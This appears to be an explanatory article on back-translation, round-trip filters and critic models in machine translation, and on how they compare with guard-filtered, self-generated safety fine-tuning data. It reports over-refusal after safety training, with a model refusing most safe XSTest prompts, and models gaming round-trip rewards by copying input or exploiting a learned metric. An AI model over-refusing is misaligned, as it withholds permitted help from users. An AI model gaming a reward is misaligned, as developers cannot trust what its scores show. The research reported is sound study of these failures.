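# Round-trip back-translation and quality critics as filters for self-generated safety training data

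## What are back-translation, round trips and critics?

Back-translation makes training data for machine translation from text that exists in only one language. A model translates each sentence into the other language, and the original and its translation together become a new training example. Machine translations contain mistakes, so developers often check the new examples before using them. One check is the round trip, in which they translate a sentence into the other language, translate the result back, and compare it with the original. Some developers of language models now build safety training data in a similar way. The model writes example responses, and a second model, the critic, scores them so that the developers can discard the bad ones. It is an open question how much of what researchers learned about back-translation and round trips applies to safety data.

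### Text in two languages

A translation model learns from parallel data, which consists of sentences paired with their human translations. A typical source is the proceedings of a multilingual parliament. *Mobilizing the Archive* (Meng, Bateman and Anastasopoulos, 2026) reports that models are usually trained on tens to hundreds of millions of pairs. Very few languages have that much. Automatic searches of the web for matching sentences work reliably for only about 200 languages, and *NSL-MT* (2025) gives 15,000 pairs as the practical limit for most of the world's 7,000 or more languages. *Omnilingual MT* (Alastruey, Bafna and colleagues, 2026) describes a Meta system for 1,600 languages. For many of these, the only parallel text is the Bible, and some lack even that. Biblical language is old and formal, so a model that learns to write from it will write strangely. Meng and colleagues instead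 extracted an average of 2,578 pairs per language for 20 languages from scanned grammar books and dictionaries.

Paying translators, the obvious remedy, is usually too expensive for the languages that need it most, as *Get away with less* (2026) notes in a study that includes Mizo, a language of north-eastern India.

Text in a single language is much easier to find than translated pairs. Sennrich, Haddow and Birch (2015), in *Improving Neural Machine Translation Models with Monolingual Data*, had 4.2 million English–German pairs and 160 million untranslated German sentences. To build a better English-to-German system, they trained a German-to-English model on the pairs and used it to translate 3.6 million of the untranslated sentences. They then mixed the resulting synthetic pairs (pairs in which a model wrote at least one side) with the human ones.

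The direction matters because the final system learns to produce the German side of each new pair, which is text that a person wrote. The English side is machine output and may be clumsy or wrong, but the final system only uses it as input. *Iterative Back-Translation for Neural Machine Translation* (Hoang, Koehn and colleagues, 2018) later repeated the procedure in both directions, with each improved model producing the next round's data for the other.

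### One sentence, out and back

With 4.2 million pairs to learn from, a reverse model is decent. Imankulova, Sato and Komachi (2017), in *Improving Low-Resource Neural Machine Translation with Filtered Pseudo-parallel Corpus*, had 10,231 pairs of Russian and Japanese. A model trained on so little produces a great deal of rubbish, and they used a round trip to find it:

1. Translate a Japanese sentence, written by a person, into Russian.
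2. Translate that Russian back into Japanese with a second model.
3. Score the returned Japanese against the original.
4. Sort all the sentences by score and drop those below a cut-off.
5. Train on what remains, pairing the machine's Russian with the original Japanese.

The returned Japanese never enters the training set. It exists only to produce the score.

One Japanese sentence in the experiment means "I missed the last train". In the first round, the Russian translation meant "I missed the train", and the Japanese that came back meant "I was late for the train", which scored 0.00 out of a possible 1. By the third round, with retrained models, the Russian included the word "last", and the Japanese that came back was almost identical to the original, with a different word for "I". It scored 0.80.

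The score is BLEU, the most familiar measure in machine translation. It measures how much of the wording of a machine's output also occurs in a reference text. The calculation takes the share of the output's single words that appear in the reference, then does the same for runs of two, three and four words, and combines the four shares:

$$\text{BLEU} = B \cdot (p_1\, p_2\, p_3\, p_4)^{1/4}$$

Here $p_n$ is the share of $n$-word runs in the output that match the reference, and $B$ is a penalty for output shorter than the reference. Against the reference "I missed the last train", the output "I missed the train" matches on all four words, two of three word pairs, one of two triples, and no four-word runs. BLEU multiplies these shares, so the single zero makes the whole score zero, though a reader would call the sentence nearly right. Variants of the formula soften this. It also matters less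 when BLEU is used in the ordinary way, to score a system on thousands of sentences at once, because some four-word runs will nearly always match.

Scores for whole systems usually run from 0 to 100. Back-translation raised a single English-to-German model's score from 22.8 to 25.7 on the 2015 news test that Sennrich and colleagues used. Adding German sentences with a placeholder instead of the English raised it only to 23.2, so even imperfect machine translations helped as source text.

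### Critics, thresholds and acceptance rates

A critic is any model or rule that scores a generated example so that a developer can keep or discard it. A round trip scored with BLEU is one of many critics. Alastruey and colleagues compare the source sentence directly with its translation, without translating back. They use a model to convert both into lists of numbers, which are close together when the sentences have similar meanings, whatever their language, and measure the distance between them. Simple rules then catch particular failures, such as a translation that repeats itself or copies the source.

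With any critic, the developer picks a threshold and keeps the examples that score at or above it. The higher the threshold, the stricter the filter. The acceptance rate is the share of generated examples kept, and it falls or stays the same as strictness rises. Imankulova and colleagues translated 160,760 Japanese sentences into another language and back. At a threshold of 0.1, they kept 10.32%, or about 16,600 pairs. At a threshold of 1.0, which requires the returned sentence to match the original exactly, they kept 0.39%, or 634 pairs.

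The acceptance rate depends on the generator as well as the critic. When the same researchers ran the same filter on German and English, with models trained on 4.5 million pairs, the 0.1 threshold kept 74.74%. A low rate can therefore result from a strict critic or a poor generator, and we can't tell which from the rate alone.

Filters of this kind are still in routine use. The Omnilingual MT team generated about 400 million back-translated sentences and kept roughly 230 million (the body text of their paper gives 270 million). They filtered well-resourced languages strictly, keeping about 30 million of 100 million sentences, and filtered less strictly where data was scarce.

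### Safety fine-tuning

A language model first learns from a very large body of text. Developers then fine-tune it by training it further on a smaller set of chosen examples. In safety fine-tuning, each example is a user prompt together with the response the model should give, such as a refusal when the prompt asks for help with a fraud, or a recipe when it asks how to make soup.

Developers mix harmless prompts with ordinary, helpful answers into safety training data because a model trained only on refusals tends to refuse harmless requests too, which is called over-refusal. A common test for it is XSTest, which has 250 safe prompts that look dangerous, such as a question about how to kill a frozen computer program. In *Safety for Whom?*, López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, only on refusals of harmful political prompts. Its average rate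 of unsafe responses on three broader benchmarks fell from 26.26% to 0.14%, but its refusals of the safe XSTest prompts rose from 2% to 74%. Over-refusal can also increase with the number of refusals in the training data. In *Refuse without Refusal* (2026), a Llama model answered 48% of the safe XSTest prompts after training with 256 safety examples that contained a bare refusal, and 24% after training with 1,024.

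People are slow and expensive at writing responses for safety training, so many developers have used a larger "teacher" model instead. The teacher reasons and writes differently from the model being trained, the "student", and training on its responses can damage skills unrelated to safety. *ThinkSafe* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2026) measured this on reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. Qwen3-0.6B averaged 44.95% on four reasoning benchmarks before safety training, 39.86% after training on responses from a far larger teacher, and 43.97% after training on its own responses. The 8-billion-parameter model in the same family, however, improved after training on the teacher's data. The possibility of damage still gives developers a reason to use self-generated safety data, in which the model being trained writes its own responses to harmful and harmless prompts.

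There is an obvious catch, since a model that needs safety training will often comply with harmful requests. Lee and colleagues get around it by placing an instruction before each harmful prompt, to the effect that the prompt is harmful and the model should refuse. They then leave the instruction out of the training example, so that the model learns to refuse without it. Harmless prompts go in unaltered. (A related technique, instruction back-translation, works in the opposite direction and generates prompts to suit existing responses.)

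The instruction does not always work, so the pipeline needs a critic. This is usually a guard model, a classifier trained to label prompts or responses as safe or unsafe. Lee and colleagues use Llama-Guard-3 and keep only the responses it labels safe. *DDOR* (2026) describes GuardReasoner, one of the newer guards that write out an analysis before giving a label. A guard's label reflects the categories of harm its developers chose. López-Ávila and colleagues point out that the elections category in Llama-Guard-3 covers false information about how voting works but not political manipulation. A "safe" label also does not show that a response is useful, since a guard can  label a refusal to give the soup recipe safe.

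| | Filtered back-translation (Imankulova and colleagues) | Self-generated safety data (Lee and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Generator | A Japanese-to-Russian translation model | The language model that will train on the data, with an instruction to refuse harmful prompts |
| Raw material | Japanese sentences written by people | Harmful and harmless prompts |
| Critic | Translation back into Japanese, scored by BLEU against the original | A guard model that labels each response safe or unsafe |
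| What is kept | Machine-written Russian paired with the original Japanese | Prompts paired with machine-written responses labelled safe |

Back-translation trains a system to produce human text from machine-written input. The safety pipeline instead trains the model to produce machine-written text, so the model learns to reproduce any fault the guard misses. The guard also has no reference to compare a response against, whereas the output of a round trip can be compared with the original sentence.

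### Too loose or too strict

In both pipelines the developer must set a threshold on a critic that makes mistakes. If the threshold is too loose, errors enter training. When Imankulova and colleagues added all their synthetic pairs without filtering, they had nearly seventeen times as much data, but the Russian-to-Japanese test score fell from 18.71 to 17.05. In safety training, the equivalent error is a harmful response presented to the model as the right answer.

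A critic that is too strict leaves little data to train on. The 634 pairs that came back from the round trip unchanged would have added about 6% to the original Russian–Japanese data. The remaining data may also be unrepresentative. López-Ávila and colleagues found that one attempt per prompt, followed by a guard check, left 8,009 harmful prompts without an acceptable refusal, or 19.88% of the pool they audited. A pipeline that drops such prompts may be dropping the hardest ones.

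Some filters have this bias built in. Lee and colleagues tested a rule from earlier work that samples five responses to each prompt, without any instruction to refuse, and keeps the prompt only if the guard labels all five safe. If each response passes with probability $\alpha$, the rule keeps the prompt with probability $\alpha^5$. It therefore keeps 59% of the prompts that the model handles safely nine times in ten, but only about one in 400 of those it handles safely three times in ten, even though the model has far more to learn from them.

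## How does a translation model learn from its own output, and how are its errors reinforced?

In iterative back-translation, each model trains on another model's output, including its errors. Translation systems still improved this way for years. Whether an error fades or spreads depends largely on whether it is on the source or target side of the training pair, and on how many human translations contradict it.

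### The loop, step by step

The algorithm of Hoang and colleagues starts from a set of human-translated pairs and a stock of untranslated text in each language. To build a German-to-English system, it runs as follows:

1. Train an English-to-German model on the human pairs.
2. Use it to translate English sentences into German.
3. Train a German-to-English model on the human pairs plus these synthetic pairs, with the machine's German as the input and the original English as the output.
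4. Use that model to translate German sentences into English.
5. Train a new English-to-German model on the human pairs plus the pairs from step 4, with the machine's English as the input and the original German as the output.
6. Go back to step 2, and repeat until the models stop improving.

Every training set keeps the human pairs, but each round replaces the synthetic pairs with translations by a newer model, so an early mistake drops out of the data unless a later model repeats it. Abdulmumin, Galadanci and Isa (2020), in *Iterative Batch Back-Translation for Neural Machine Translation*, suspected that early noise still outweighed later improvements when every round translated all the text. They proposed translating a new batch each round, but reported no experiments.

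### How good the generator has to be

In 2018, Hoang and colleagues measured how much the first model's quality matters. They saved an English-to-German model at three stages of its training, used each version to translate English news, and trained a separate German-to-English system on each set of translations. Synthetic pairs made up half of each system's training data.

| Passes through the data when training the generator | Generator's BLEU | Final system's BLEU | Gain |
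|---|---|---|---|
| No synthetic pairs | – | 29.6 | – |
| 0.15 | 10.6 | 29.6 | 0.0 |
| 1.5 | 21.0 | 31.1 | +1.5 |
| 10 | 23.7 | 32.5 | +2.9 |

The worst generator neither helped nor harmed the final system, even though half of the text that system trained on was very poor German. The last 2.7 points of generator quality improved the final system nearly as much as the 10.4 points before them. With the languages swapped, the three gains were 0.0, 1.5 and 2.2.

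A second round then raised the German-to-English score from 32.5 to 33.6. The loop doesn't account for all of that gain, because the researchers also gave the second generator a deeper network.

They ran more rounds with about 100,000 human pairs, where a better generator ought to matter most:

| | French to English | English to French | Farsi to English | English to Farsi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
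| Human pairs only | 16.7 | 18.0 | 21.7 | 16.4 |
| Back-translation | 22.1 | 21.5 | 22.1 | 16.7 |
| One extra round | 22.5 | 22.7 | 22.7 | 17.1 |
| Two extra rounds | 22.6 | 22.6 | 22.6 | 17.2 |

The first extra round of back-translation improved every score slightly, and the next changed no score by more than 0.1. Changing the type of generator helped French more. One round with an older statistical translator gave scores of 23.7 from French into English and 23.5 from English into French, both higher than any number of neural rounds produced. The change made little difference for Farsi.

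### Errors in the input and errors in the output

Why did a generator scoring 10.6 do no damage? The training objective gives most of the answer. Bathla, Singla and Singla (2026), in *Back-Translation Still Matters*, write the two ways of using a human sentence $m$ side by side. In back-translation, a model translates $m$ into $\hat{s}$, and the system in training minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{back}} = -\log p_\theta(m \mid \hat{s})$$

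In self-training, the model translates $m$ into $\hat{t}$ and then minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{self}} = -\log p_\theta(\hat{t} \mid m)$$

The model learns to produce the text to the left of the bar. In back-translation, that text is always the human sentence, so a wrong word in $\hat{s}$ wastes some training and may weaken the learned correspondence between the languages, but the model isn't trained to produce the error. In self-training, the flawed translation is the target, so the model is trained to reproduce its errors. The same problem arises in forward translation generally, where the targets are translations of source-language text by any model. *Domain Adaptation and Multi-Domain Adaptation for Neural Machine Translation* (2021), a survey, suggests this as a reason forward translation was the less common method.

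Bogoychev and Sennrich (2019), in *Domain, Translationese and Noise in Synthetic Data for Neural Machine Translation*, compared back-translation with forward translation. For Estonian to English, they made synthetic pairs with a weak and a stronger generator. Back-translation with the weak generator (12 BLEU) raised the final system's score from 19.1 to 20.1 on one test set and from 20.0 to 20.5 on another. Forward translation with the weak generator (15 BLEU) lowered the scores to 17.1 and 17.8. In both Estonian and Finnish, each point of generator quality improved the final system more with forward translation than with back-translation.

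BLEU comparisons between the methods need care because test sets of that period mixed sentences originally written in the source language with sentences that people had translated into it. Back-translation did far better on the translated sentences. In the same researchers' French-to-English experiments, forward translation usually had the higher BLEU on text originally written in French. But when four native English speakers rated the output's fluency from 1 to 5, without knowing which system had produced it, they preferred back-translation on both kinds of text. On originally French text, back-translation averaged 4.05, the system without synthetic data 3.87, and forward translation 3.60. Forward translation trains the system to produce machine-written English, so the objective would lead us to expect its lower fluency.

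The effect is much stronger when a language model has little ability in the language. Bathla and colleagues took a Llama model with 3 billion parameters and 40,000 untranslated sentences each in English and Odia, a language of eastern India. They scored translations into Odia with ChrF++, which counts matching runs of characters and words and goes up to 100. The original model scored 7.18. After three cycles of self-training it scored 0.54, and 99% of its outputs contained no Odia script. Most were in English. Back-translation on the same text, without any human-translated sentence pairs, raised the score to 19.39. Adding 1,000 human-translated pairs raised it to 41.32, compared with 25.13 for those pairs alone. In Swahili, which the original model handled better, the self-trained model still wrote in Swahili but scored lower than the original.

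Another metric in this experiment, XCOMET-XXL, is a trained model that does not check what language a translation is in. It scored the mostly English outputs between 29.60 and 42.27, while the untouched model had scored about 20. The researchers discarded those scores as invalid. A developer who had used the metric as a critic without reading the outputs would have thought that self-training was working.

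### When self-training works anyway

A translation model can improve by learning from its own output. In *Revisiting Self-Training for Neural Sequence Generation*, He, Gu and colleagues (2019) trained an English-to-German model on 100,000 human-translated pairs. They had it translate the English side of the remaining 3.8 million or so pairs, trained on those translations, and then fine-tuned on the human-translated pairs again. Over three rounds, BLEU rose by about 3 points from a baseline of 15.6.

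This is puzzling, because in theory nothing should have happened. If a model with parameters $\theta$ trains on random samples of its own output $y$ for an input $x$, then

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\big[\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(y \mid x)\big] = 0$$

The model already assigns each of its outputs the probability with which it generates that output, so the updates from training on these samples cancel on average, and the model has nothing to learn from them.

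The experiment departed from the equation in two ways. The model generated its translations by beam search, which looks for a highly probable sentence instead of drawing one at random, and it trained with dropout, which switches off random parts of the network at each step. One round gave 17.5 with both changes and 16.0, close to the baseline, with neither. Also dropping, masking and shuffling words in the input sentences gave 19.3 after one round and a total gain of over 6 points after three.

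He and colleagues explain this as smoothing. Under noise, the model has to give the same translation for many slightly different inputs, so an answer spreads to neighbouring sentences. This corrects a wrong answer if most of its neighbours are right, but can make a right answer worse if most are wrong. They saw both effects in a toy task of adding two numbers, although the average error fell from 7.6 to 4.5.

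So self-training needs a model that is already right more often than not on similar inputs, and fine-tuning on human pairs seems to help it keep the good corrections. The Odia model had neither advantage, but the two experiments also differ in many other ways, including how they generated the translations. If a critic removes some of the samples, the pushes in the equation no longer cancel, and the model moves towards the kind of sample the critic keeps.

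### Noise that helps and noise that ruins

Noise in the input can help when the output side is human text. In *Understanding Back-Translation at Scale*, Edunov, Ott and colleagues (2018) added 24 million synthetic pairs to 5.2 million human ones for English-to-German translation. They generated the English side by beam search, by random sampling, and by beam search with added noise. To add the noise, they deleted a tenth of the words, replaced another tenth with a placeholder, and moved the rest by up to three positions. The average BLEU score over five test sets was 31.00 without synthetic pairs, 31.78 with plain beam search, 33.51 with sampling and 33.43 with noised beam search.

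The sampled translations were plainly worse as translations. One opened with "Mr President", which was not in the original. Edunov and colleagues argue that beam search produces text that is too regular, so the system fits it within a few passes and then learns little more from it. Bogoychev and Sennrich describe a rival explanation by Caswell and colleagues, that noise just marks a pair as synthetic, which lets the system treat it differently. If so, a special tag would work equally well.

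Noise from sampling stopped helping when human-translated sentence pairs were scarce, because a weak generator's output is already noisy enough. With only 80,000 pairs, the generator scored 13.5, and plain beam search worked better than sampling. Bathla and colleagues also found in 2026 that switching from sampling to beam search raised their Odia score from 41.32 to 45.36.

The kind of noise also matters enormously. In 2018, Khayrallah and Koehn, in *On the Impact of Various Types of Noise on Neural Machine Translation*, added artificial noise to clean German–English training data, in amounts up to the size of the clean set. Their German-to-English system scored 27.2 on clean data alone. With as many noisy pairs as clean ones, it scored as follows:

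| Type of noise | In the German input | In the English output |
|---|---|---|
| Words in random order | 25.5 | 26.1 |
| Text in French | 26.8 | 25.0 |
| Untranslated copy of the other side | 26.9 | 3.2 |

Pairs of unrelated sentences, the most common fault in the inspected web data, lowered the score only to 25.3. Scrambled words did slightly more damage in the input than in the output, so input errors are not always less harmful. Untranslated copies did far more damage. When the "English" output repeated the German input, adding copies equal to 5% of the clean data cut the score to 17.6. At 20%, the system copied 60% of the test sentences word for word.

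Copying is an easy rule to learn, and it applies to every sentence. Scrambled or unrelated outputs follow no such rule, so the system learns little from them and relies on the clean pairs. Generation can then make copying more common than it was in the training data. Khayrallah and Koehn cite Ott and colleagues, whose training data contained less than 2% copies but whose systems produced a higher proportion of them under beam search.

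In *The Curious Case of Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation*, Raunak, Menezes and Junczys-Dowmunt (2021) studied how back-translation amplifies hallucinations, which are translations, often fluent, that are unrelated to the source. They added 21,000 bad pairs to 160,000 clean ones. The bad pairs contained only 21 target sentences, each appearing 1,000 times with a different, unrelated source each time. The resulting English-to-German system scored 27.93 BLEU, close to the 28.33 of a system trained on clean data. But when it back-translated a million English sentences, about 176,000 of them received a translation that it also gave to another sentence. There were only 65 such cases for a system trained with the same number of bad pairs, made by repeating 21 fixed pairs.

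A fault that lowered the test score by 0.4 BLEU had thus spread through much of the generated data. Raunak and colleagues did not train another system on that data, so they measured how much the errors multiply during generation but not how they affect the next round of training.

### One wrong word, two rounds

Kim, Graça and Ney (2020), in *When and Why is Unsupervised Neural Machine Translation Useless?*, give an example of the kind of error that the loop can't fix. They studied systems that learn only from untranslated text. One such system translated *vier Karten* ("four maps"), in a German headline, as "Eight things". The system had learned that a number belonged there, but "four" and "eight" appear in the same kinds of sentence, and untranslated text gives no clue which of them *vier* means.

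Suppose that a German-to-English model makes this mistake every time, and follow it through the loop:

- **Round one.** The model translates *vier Karten* as "eight maps". The English-to-German model trains on "eight maps" as input and *vier Karten* as output, and learns to translate "eight" as *vier*.
- **Round two.** The English-to-German model translates the English sentence "eight people came" as *vier Leute kamen*. The German-to-English model trains on *vier Leute kamen* as input and "eight people came" as output. It learns that *vier* means "eight", which is the mistake it began with.

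Every output in this example is a correct sentence that a person wrote. Human text on the output side protects a model's grammar and style, but not the match in meaning between the two languages. Self-training leads to the same error sooner, because the model trains on *vier* as "eight" in the first round.

If the models translate "four" as *acht* (eight) and *acht* back as "four", the round trip recovers the original word despite both mistakes. Kim and colleagues point out that the training loss measures only how well the model recovers the original sentence, so any one-to-one code between the languages would satisfy it. The simplest such code is copying the input unchanged. A round-trip filter would also accept the mistranslated pairs, because it too checks only whether the original is recovered.

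They showed this with two toy languages, one made of lower-case letters and the other of capitals. A model could solve the task by changing the case, which counted as translation, or by leaving it unchanged. The model learned to translate in all 10 runs when it started with matching representations for *a* and *A*, but in only 2 of 10 when it started with unrelated ones. The loss reached zero in all 20 runs, so nobody could have told from it which runs had learned to translate.

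Evidence from outside the loop breaks the pattern. A few human-translated pairs with *vier* on one side and "four" on the other are enough, and the algorithm of Hoang and colleagues includes the human-translated pairs in every round. A small set of pairs will cover "four" but not most rare words, so errors of this type presumably last longest in rare words.

In *Improving Low-Resource Machine Translation via Round-Trip Reinforcement Learning*, Attia and Aji (2026) reward a model directly for recovering the original English sentence after a round-trip translation. They start from a model trained on many human translations, so most of its links between words and their translations should already be sound.

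### Poor starts and strong starts

Whether the loop works depends partly on the first model. Kim and colleagues compared a system pre-trained on only 10,000 sentences with one pre-trained on 20 million. The first never learned to translate properly, even with 20 million sentences for the loop, while the second reached 20 BLEU with 100,000. Language distance also mattered. Without human pairs, the method scored 23.8 BLEU from German to English but only 1.5 from Chinese and 0.6 from Gujarati.

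Artetxe, Labaka and colleagues (2020), in *Do all Roads Lead to Rome?*, at first seem to have found the opposite. They started the loop for German and English from six different translators, including a commercial system built on hand-written rules. The starting system supplied a shrinking share of the translations for the first 30 of 60 rounds, after which the loop ran by itself, without human-translated pairs. From German to English, the starting systems scored between 15.2 and 32.5, and the final systems between 25.0 and 29.6. The final systems' translations also resembled each other more than the starting systems' translations had.

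The two results are compatible if the loop only works above some minimum starting quality. All six translators could produce recognisable translations between two closely related languages, while the poorly prepared system could not. The loop seems to bring different systems towards the same level if they start above the minimum, and to fail below it because their output is too poor to learn from. Nobody has established where the minimum lies, and the existing scores can't show it because they come from different test sets and languages.

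The best starting system, which had trained on all the available human pairs, began above the common level and fell from 32.5 to 29.6 once the loop replaced those pairs with synthetic ones. The rule-based translator started slightly below a statistical system (19.1 against 19.6) but led to a higher final score (27.3 against 25.0). Artetxe and colleagues suggest that a starting system's vocabulary and accuracy matter more than its fluency. That fits the example of *vier*, since the loop can learn fluency from human text but must get its word translations from elsewhere.

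### When more synthetic pairs stop helping

Synthetic sentence pairs can be nearly as good as human-translated ones. Edunov and colleagues started with 640,000 human-translated pairs and added either more human-translated pairs or back-translations of the same target sentences. The back-translations gave 83% of the improvement that the extra human-translated pairs gave on news, and 67% on a mixture of other texts.

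Returns do diminish. Bathla and colleagues varied the amount of untranslated text while keeping 1,000 human pairs. The XCOMET-XXL score into Odia rose from 42.05 with none to 61.0 with 20,000 sentences per language, 66.3 with 40,000 and 67.9 with 80,000. (Here the model did write Odia, so the metric's blindness to language is less of a worry.)

*The Saturation Point of Backtranslation in High Quality Low-Resource English–Gujarati Machine Translation* (Arif, 2025) reports a case where adding synthetic data made a translation model slightly worse. Arif fine-tuned mBART50, a multilingual translation model, on about 50,000 human-translated sentence pairs and reached 43.8 BLEU. Arif then generated some 70,000 synthetic pairs, filtered them by length and word overlap, and added the remaining 52,000 to the training data, which lowered the score to 43.0. Training on the synthetic pairs alone gave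 12.0.

Arif concludes that the model had already learned what it could, and that clean synthetic data had nothing to add. The score of 12.0 suggests instead that the synthetic pairs were not very good or not very relevant. The human pairs, including those in the validation set, came largely from software menus and short example sentences, while the synthetic ones came from websites and local news. Arif also describes using the English-to-Gujarati model to translate from Gujarati into English, but gives no score for those translations. Her filter checked lengths and overlap, which would not catch a fluent mistranslation.

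Synthetic data can still help when the baseline is strong. Edunov and colleagues gained 2.5 points even with 5.2 million human pairs, and Bathla and colleagues still gained nearly 8 XCOMET-XXL points in Odia when they had 10,000 human pairs instead of 1,000. We therefore can't predict from the number of human pairs when synthetic data will stop helping. That depends on whether the new pairs contain anything the system has not already learned, and on how much of it is correct.

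## What does a round-trip score detect, and what does it miss?

Round-trip translation turns the original text $x$ into a translation $y$, then uses a backward model to turn $y$ into the returned text $\hat{x}$. The score compares only $\hat{x}$ with $x$, so it measures whether that particular backward model can recover the original from the translation. This is related to translation quality, but bad translations can score high and good ones can score low.

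Imankulova and colleagues give an example of what the test catches. Their Japanese-to-Russian model translated "I can sing" as the Russian for "yes". For comparison, they also tried a fluency model as a critic, which scores how probable a sentence is as Russian and ignores the Japanese. It gave the translation 0.94 out of 1, since "yes" is flawless Russian. The round trip gave it 0.00, because the backward model returned the Japanese for "yes". (Adding data filtered by fluency never beat the human pairs alone on the test set, while adding data filtered by round trip usually did.)

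If a forward model translates both "I can sing" and "I can swim" as "yes", even a better backward model could not determine which sentence was the original, because its input is the same in both cases. Lost information lowers the score on average, so round trips are good at detecting omissions unless the backward model can predict what was omitted.

### Bad translations that pass

A model that copies its input instead of translating it gets a perfect round-trip score if the backward model copies the sentence again. Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026) saw this in *Learning to Translate by Translating*, when they trained an 8-billion-parameter language model and rewarded it only for round-trip BLEU. The model quickly stopped translating and returned Chinese sentences unchanged.

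Once copying was penalised, the model began to translate word by word. A complaint about customer service came out as "The following processing simply no word, basic are I said step". English like this is easy to turn back into Chinese because it keeps the Chinese word order. The model's average of BLEU and xCOMET, a learned quality score, fell from 31.2 before training to 26.2 after.

A round trip can also miss an error because the return translation reverses it. Somers (2005), in *Round-Trip Translation*, put "tit for tat" through an online translator and got the meaningless Portuguese *melharuco para o tat*. The system had translated "tit" as the name of a bird and left "tat" in English, but it translated the result back to the original "tit for tat". The swap of *vier* and *acht* passes a round trip for the same reason.

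### Good translations that fail

Even two human translators would not reproduce a text word for word after a round trip, as Somers points out, and a score based on wording penalises the difference. One Japanese sentence in Imankulova and colleagues' data means "Why were you late?" In the second round of training, the Russian translation was correct, but the Japanese that came back was closer to "Why such a delay?" and scored 0.00, so the filter dropped the translation. In the third round, the Russian wrongly meant "Why did you do it?" It came back as "Why did you do such a thing?" and scored 0.53, because the Japanese shares its first word and its ending with the original, so the filter kept the wrong translation.

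An acceptable translation can also get a low round-trip score because of a mistake in the translation back. Somers had "Select this link to look at our home page" translated into Italian and got an acceptable sentence, but the English back-translation began "Selections this connection in order to watch". A low score does not show which direction went wrong. *M-GATE* (2026), a benchmark that scores language models on round trips through 29 languages, lists this as a limitation of its method.

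Researchers who use round trips for other tasks have tried to identify which step caused a failure. In *The Communication Bottleneck* (2026), one language model turns a formula into a word problem and another tries to recover the formula from it. To decide which model caused a failure, the researchers take a vote across 16 models that read the same problem. If most of them misread it, the problem is probably badly written. *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair* (2026) describes a pipeline that turns text into a formal statement, back into text, and into a formal statement again. If the two formal statements differ, a diagnosis step examines all four versions and predicts which of the three translations first changed the meaning, and the pipeline then tries to repair that translation.

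A plain filter does neither. It drops the pair whichever model was at fault, so a weak backward model wastes good translations.

### How much signal is left?

Somers tested whether these failures average out over longer texts. He used five online systems to translate four texts of about 100 sentences each, then translate them back. The BLEU scores of the translations and of the round trips were unrelated, with a correlation of –0.04, where 1 would be perfect agreement. The round trip often scored higher than the translation, particularly when the translation was poor. Systems of that period substituted word for word when they couldn't analyse a sentence, and BLEU counts matching words even if the sentence makes no sense. One returned sentence began "Everyone of which here delighted become us that the courts it released" and would still have scored 0.59. A different word-matching score gave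 a correlation of 0.61, so the lack of correlation was partly due to BLEU.

Later researchers compared meaning instead of wording. Moon, Cho and Park (2020), in *Revisiting Round-Trip Translation for Quality Estimation*, compared numerical representations of the original and returned sentences, much as the Omnilingual MT filter does. Their scores agreed with human judgements more closely than any entry in a 2019 competition for scoring translations without reference translations, and the choice of backward system made little difference. Skorobogat, Prabhu and Bethge (2026), in *Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss*, had a language model judge the differences between the original and returned texts. Their ranking of three models, each tested with and without extended reasoning, almost matched that of users of LMArena, a site where people compare chatbots'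 answers, with a correlation of 0.94.

Skorobogat and colleagues attribute the older failures to copying by statistical systems, and argue that modern translation models don't have this flaw. Liu and colleagues' model did copy, but only after training that rewarded copying. A round-trip score can therefore be a sound way to evaluate models that weren't trained on it, but a poor training target.

A correlation of 0.94 between rankings of models is also little evidence that a round-trip score can judge single sentences, as a filter must. In *INVAR-Agri*, Oksanen (2026) reviews earlier work and notes that meaning-based round-trip scores agreed well with human ratings of whole systems but only weakly with ratings of individual sentences.

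*Can We Triage LLM Translation Errors in Classical Texts Without Human References?* (2026) reports results for 3,000 individual English translations from Pali, the language of early Buddhist scriptures. The researchers translated each one back into Pali and ranked them by how much of the original wording had disappeared. Reviewing the worst 20%, or 600 translations, would have caught 139 of roughly 207 major errors, compared with about 41 in a random 600. But the other 461 had no major error, so a filter that dropped all 600 would lose more than three translations without a major error for every one it removed with a major error. The sample was also unusually easy to rank because the researchers had deliberately included many high-risk items. A score that needed no back-translation did slightly better, catching 147 major errors, including 128 that the round-trip score also caught.

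### Round trips as a reward

A filter uses the score once, to keep or drop a finished example. In reinforcement learning, the model generates several candidates, and training makes those with above-average scores more likely. In *Improving Low-Resource Machine Translation via Round-Trip Reinforcement Learning*, Attia and Aji used this method to train NLLB, a translation model from Meta that covers about 200 languages. The model translated each of 6,000 English sentences into a given language four times, then translated each result back into English four times. The reward was the ChrF++ similarity between the returned English and the original. Training rewarded only the return translations, but one network handles both directions, so the outward translations changed too.

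The table gives ChrF++ scores for translation out of English, measured against human translations, for the version of NLLB with 600 million parameters.

| | Before training | After back-translation | After round-trip reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dyula | 18.03 | 20.13 | 22.50 |
| Wolof | 20.73 | 23.57 | 23.96 |
| Central Aymara | 24.38 | 27.34 | 28.13 |
| Bhojpuri | 43.07 | 45.36 | 43.97 |
| Friulian | 45.75 | 47.38 | 47.61 |
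| Russian | 48.80 | 53.31 | 52.79 |

The reward improved translation in every language, and it beat back-translation in the three where NLLB was weakest. With the 1.3-billion-parameter version of NLLB, back-translation was slightly ahead on average, at 38.4 against 38.2. The reward needs only English text, while back-translation needs text in the other language.

Because the reward doesn't score the intermediate text, the model could have learned to write nonsense that it could decode. Attia and Aji checked for this with separate language models. After training, these rated the translations as slightly more fluent in five of the six languages and very slightly less fluent in the sixth, Bhojpuri.

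How the two English texts were compared made a large difference. Using BLEU as the reward raised ChrF++ by 1.60 on average, and using ChrF++ raised it by 2.47, probably because ChrF++ gives credit for partly matching words. With BLEURT, a learned measure of similarity in meaning, training on Central Aymara collapsed, and the round-trip score kept rising while the translations got worse. Learned measures of meaning make round trips more reliable as a measurement, but a model in training can exploit their mistakes. Attia and Aji tested only fairly small models and warn that this method too can reinforce a model's errors and biases.

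Liu and colleagues use a learned score in a different place. Their reward for a correctly formatted answer is

$$R = 1 + \text{COMETkiwi}(x, y) + \text{BLEU}(\hat{x}, x) - \text{BLEU}(x, y) - m$$

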